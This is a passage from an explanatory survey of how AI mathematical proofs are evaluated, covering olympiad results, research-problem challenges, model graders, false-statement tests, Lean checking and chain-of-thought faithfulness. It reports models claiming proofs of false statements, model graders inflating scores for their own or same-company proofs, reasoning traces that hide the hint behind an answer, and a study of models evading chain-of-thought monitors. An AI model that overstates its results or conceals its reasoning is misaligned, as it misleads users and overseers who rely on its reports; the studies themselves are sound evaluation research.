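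A year later, the best models could write proofs at this level. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) gives models' results on the 2026 USAMO alongside their scores on contests that need only a final answer.

| Model | Final-answer contests | USAMO 2026 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
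| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.4 on final answers but scored 21 points lower on proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 came fourth of these six on final answers and last on proofs. There were only six proof problems, so small differences mean little, but these gaps are large enough to suggest that final-answer scores don't reliably predict how well a model writes proofs.

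Results at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) show the same progress. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 in 2025. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), former medalists, not the IMO, graded OpenAI's proofs. In 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) announced perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that Xiaohongshu told reporters it had submitted its model's solutions to the IMO organizers for grading.

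### Research problems and the First Proof challenge

Olympiad problems have known solutions and experienced graders. In February 2026, First Proof, the mathematicians' project that also ran a round in the autumn, tried a harder test with ten problems from its organizers' own research. The organizers had solved the problems but had not published the proofs, so no model could have found one online.

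*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that experts judged about five of the OpenAI model's ten solutions correct. OpenAI had thought another was probably right, but withdrew that judgment after mathematicians examined the solution. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia produced six solutions that most of its assessors accepted. Both counts depend on judgment, because even specialists can disagree about whether a proof is complete or how serious a gap is.

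For the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves and asked thirty referees to review 39 solutions. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing who had written it. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that referees could ask for revisions, as journal referees do, and also considered novelty, clarity and the accuracy of citations. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that passed. This is probably the most informative way to grade a research proof, but someone has to repeat all the work for each new model.

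### Models as graders

Grading proofs with models would be much cheaper, but early attempts went badly. Petrov and colleagues gave three models a marking scheme and a correct solution, and asked them to grade the 2025 USAMO proofs. o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points on average, while the human graders gave them 0.9. o4-mini was more accurate overall, but it overrated proofs from the four OpenAI models by 8.5 points on average and proofs from the other seven models by 2.8.

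For the 2026 USAMO, Dekoninck and colleagues used a jury of three newer models and took the lowest of their scores, which almost exactly matched the final grades. Taking the lowest score clearly helped, since Gemini 3.1 Pro alone would have given Claude Opus 4.6 66.1%, compared with a final grade of 47.0%. However, the people who set the final grades had read the jury's explanations, and on the two geometry problems they assumed that the jury had found every error. The agreement is therefore less impressive than it would be with independent human grading.

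Nvidia's entry in the 2026 IMO gives a fairer test because official graders marked it. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which wrote hundreds of proofs, had models criticize them, and revised the best ones. It scored 30 points, one above the gold-medal threshold. The system's own verifier and a separate jury of models both estimated its score at about 32. The extra points all came from the two problems it failed to solve, on which the official graders gave it one point each.

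The error was only two points, but both sets of AI graders made it in the same place, so adding more graders of the same kind might not have helped. The risk grows when a system keeps revising a proof until its grader accepts it, because the errors that remain are more likely to be ones the grader cannot detect. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports that scores from one widely used automatic grader have a 0.93 correlation with human scores overall, but that the grader can be less accurate on proofs written by AI.

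### Asking for proofs of false statements

Another way to avoid difficult grading is to ask for a proof of something false. Any claimed proof must then contain an error, so the grader can reject it without finding the error. In BrokenArXiv, one of the tests that Dekoninck and colleagues maintain, the model is told to "try to prove" a conjecture that a recent paper has refuted. It gets three points for recognizing that the statement is false, two for admitting that it has no proof or has changed the statement, one for changing the statement without saying so, and none for claiming to have proved the original.

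Two related tests are ArXivMath, which requires final answers to questions from recent research, and ArXivLean, which requires proofs that a computer can check. The table gives October results in the first two columns and September results in the last.

| Model | ArXivMath: final answers | BrokenArXiv: false statements | ArXivLean: checked proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 80.2% | 35.8% |
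| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 77.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.8% | 39.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 58.0% | 17.0% |

A model that always said it could not find a proof would score 66.7% on BrokenArXiv. Gemini 4 Argon scored well below that, despite giving more correct final answers than Claude Opus 5.5. This is a serious weakness for a user who cannot check the proofs.

Not every leading model has this weakness. GPT-6 Astra gave 168 responses to the August version and never claimed to have proved a false statement. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and said it could not find a proof in the other 91. It also presented all 13 of its wrong answers on ArXivMath as guesses. In these tests, at least, its statements about its own confidence were useful.

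### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

The strictest test requires the model to write its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Every step must follow from definitions and earlier results by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks each one, so a persuasive proof with a missing step fails. If the kernel accepts the proof, the stated theorem is true, given Lean's basic axioms. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that systems built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, both solved formal versions of all six 2026 IMO problems.

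FrontierMath Erdős applies this test to open problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean in a single attempt, within limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but Epoch AI did not count it because the attempt cost $405.

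The checking software is designed to guard against cheating by the model. It accepts a proof only if the theorem matches Epoch's copy exactly, uses the same definitions and adds no assumptions. It then rechecks the whole proof with the kernel in a separate environment that the model cannot alter.

Epoch also gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it solved five of the 68, at a total cost of more than $220,000. One was a 1931 problem that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n different whole numbers, none larger than N, in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two from 1 to 2^(n−1) show that N can be half of 2^n. Erdős conjectured that N could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n, but Astra proved that N can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n.

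Some solutions were much easier to repeat than others. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts and proved another in all four, but solved two of the others only once in three attempts. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed.

By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to the benchmark's *FrontierMath Erdős* page. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release earlier that month. They do not change Astra's score of 3%, because they were produced outside the test, but they show that AI could solve more than 3% of the conjectures. The score measures what a model can find and write in Lean in one attempt for $300.

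### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October 6 release of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model shows the difference between a written proof and a checked one. The manuscripts contain solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in the October 2026 post *New Math from OpenAI* that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them, a rate readers could not have worked out from the successes alone.

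Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to the Xena Project's November 2026 post *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, about 45% of the papers came with code that a computer could check. For the other 400 or so, people or models have to find any mistakes. A sign error is easy to overlook in a long argument, but Lean would reject a proof that depended on one.

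### Is it the right theorem?

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For the natural numbers (0, 1, 2, and so on), Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, because the usual answer, −2, is not a natural number. Someone who overlooks this may state a different theorem from the one they intended, and it could be much easier to prove. The proof would be valid but would not answer the original question.

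Loosely stated problems are especially hard to translate. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project that ran an AI agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The agent settled nine statements from seven problems but clearly resolved only four of those problems. One of the others concerns "density", a term with several definitions, of certain sets. The agent disproved the conjecture under one definition and proved it under another, and a third version remains open.

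For this reason, people still have to compare the formal statement with the original. Bloom reviewed the 18 conjectures that AI had translated for FrontierMath Erdős, but Epoch warned at launch that errors might remain. *Magenta* (2026) uses another model to compare the formal statement and proof with the original problem and informal solution. That may catch mismatches, but it brings back the uncertain judgment that Lean was supposed to remove. People at least have much less to check, since one statement is usually easier to check than a whole proof.

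A model can fail a Lean test even when its mathematics is right. Its argument may rely on a known theorem that is missing from Lean's library, and the model then has to prove that theorem first. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an OpenAI model's proof resolving a famous Erdős problem about distances between points took 18 pages and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Low Lean scores can therefore reflect difficulty with formalization as well as with mathematics.

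### Errors inserted into the working

Researchers can put an error into a finished argument and see whether the model notices, instead of grading the argument. In one simple version, the model has to find the first mistake in someone else's reasoning. In tests by von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, 2026), o3 found it between 64% and 92% of the time, depending on the type of task. GPT-4, an older general model, found it between 17% and 62% of the time.

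Recovering from an error while solving a problem is a different skill. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models a school-level mathematics problem with a partly written solution and asked them to finish it. They compared the models' accuracy when the partial solution was correct and when it had been altered.

| Change to the solution | Example | Average loss | Largest loss | GPT-5.2's loss |
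|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | 40 − 7 = 89 | 18.0 | 58 | 7 |
| Different unit | Seconds instead of minutes | 8.6 | 33 | 8 |
| False claim credited to the problem's author | The author thinks 14 − 12 = 4 | 2.8 | 17 | 0 |
| Missing steps | Jumps straight to "the answer is" | 2.2 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant additions | Hockey statistics | 0.4 | 6 | 0 |

Losses are in percentage points. The largest losses were all in small models. The losses from arithmetic errors were statistically significant only for the two smallest models, so differences of a few points between large models may be due to chance. The abstract gives a loss of 20% to 30% from changed units even for the largest models, but the detailed results show only 1 to 8 points.

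The unit changes are also not always errors. If a question asks how long something takes without naming a unit, 9,600 seconds is as correct as 160 minutes, but only one matches the answer key. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge this problem.

The models handled arithmetic errors differently. When a solution contained 42 + 14 = 54, GPT-4o-mini used the 54 and got the wrong answer. Gemini 3 Flash labeled a similar error a typo and corrected it. Mistral Large's response included a plan to review the solution for mistakes, then used the right number without identifying the wrong one.

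These models were continuing a solution that someone else had supplied. Von Recum and colleagues instead altered the models' own reasoning traces. They used nine open reasoning models and 600 competition problems that all of them could solve, along with smaller sets of science and logic questions. At five points in each trace, they made one of seven changes:

- a correct step written by another model
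- a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far
- random characters
- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- an incorrect step
- an invented mathematical fact
- the start of a reasoning trace about something else.

The model then continued each altered trace eight times, and in most cases it still reached the right answer at least five times. Larger models recovered more reliably, and early changes did more damage than late ones. QwQ-32B recovered in 97% of cases when it continued altered traces from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 65% when the small model continued its own. This suggests that recovery depends mainly on the ability of the model that continues the trace.

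Models often needed extra reasoning to recover. A stray Wikipedia paragraph made QwQ-32B's traces 167% longer, even though the model usually got the answer right, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the extra reasoning.

Surprisingly, the harmless paraphrase lowered accuracy most consistently. It removed expressions such as "wait" and "let me check", and the models then used fewer of them for the rest of the trace. Other changes made such expressions more common. Adding "Wait" after an unrelated passage early in a logic problem raised the recovery rate by 20.5 points. This is good evidence that these words help models recover.

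The results are encouraging but apply to problems that every model could already solve. On such problems, a model that notices something odd can start again. On a problem near the limit of its ability, it may be unable to tell whether a step is wrong or to find another route. Recovery is also not automatic, since earlier mistakes caused more mistakes in models without thinking when Sinha and colleagues tested them on long sums.

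### Does the trace show what produced the answer?

A correct trace does not prove that the model reached its answer that way. Anthropic tested this in 2025 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one of the options. When a model switched to the suggested answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it in 25% of these cases and R1's in 39%.

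A further experiment used reinforcement learning to reward a model for choosing wrong answers that the hints suggested. The model learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings it mentioned the hints in fewer than 2% of its traces, so a reader would have seen an argument for the wrong answer but not the real reason for choosing it.

Following a hint takes almost no reasoning, so a model has little need to write about it, but a model may be unable to work through many steps without writing them down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, published by Google DeepMind researchers later in 2025, drew this distinction and found that models had much more difficulty hiding what they were doing when the task required written reasoning. Traces therefore probably reveal more about long calculations than about why a model preferred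 one option to another.

The 2026 experiments with inserted errors support a similar view. GPT-4o-mini's wrong answer followed from the altered number, so the written reasoning affected the result. Paraphrasing changed accuracy even though it was meant to preserve the content. But Mistral Large corrected an error without identifying it, which suggests that the text left out some of what led to its answer.

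This limits what graders can learn from a trace. They can judge whether the written argument is valid, which is enough for a mathematician who needs a proof, but they cannot safely conclude that the model used that argument to find the answer. The same limit applies to CoT-Pass@K, Wen and colleagues' check on the reasoning behind correct answers. Outsiders also cannot read o3's full trace.

The distinction matters most when someone wants to predict how a model will do on the next problem. A model could guess 16 regions from the doubling pattern and then justify it with a correct count of lines and crossings. A grader would rightly accept the argument, but the model's answers for six, seven and eight points would better show whether it can use the method.
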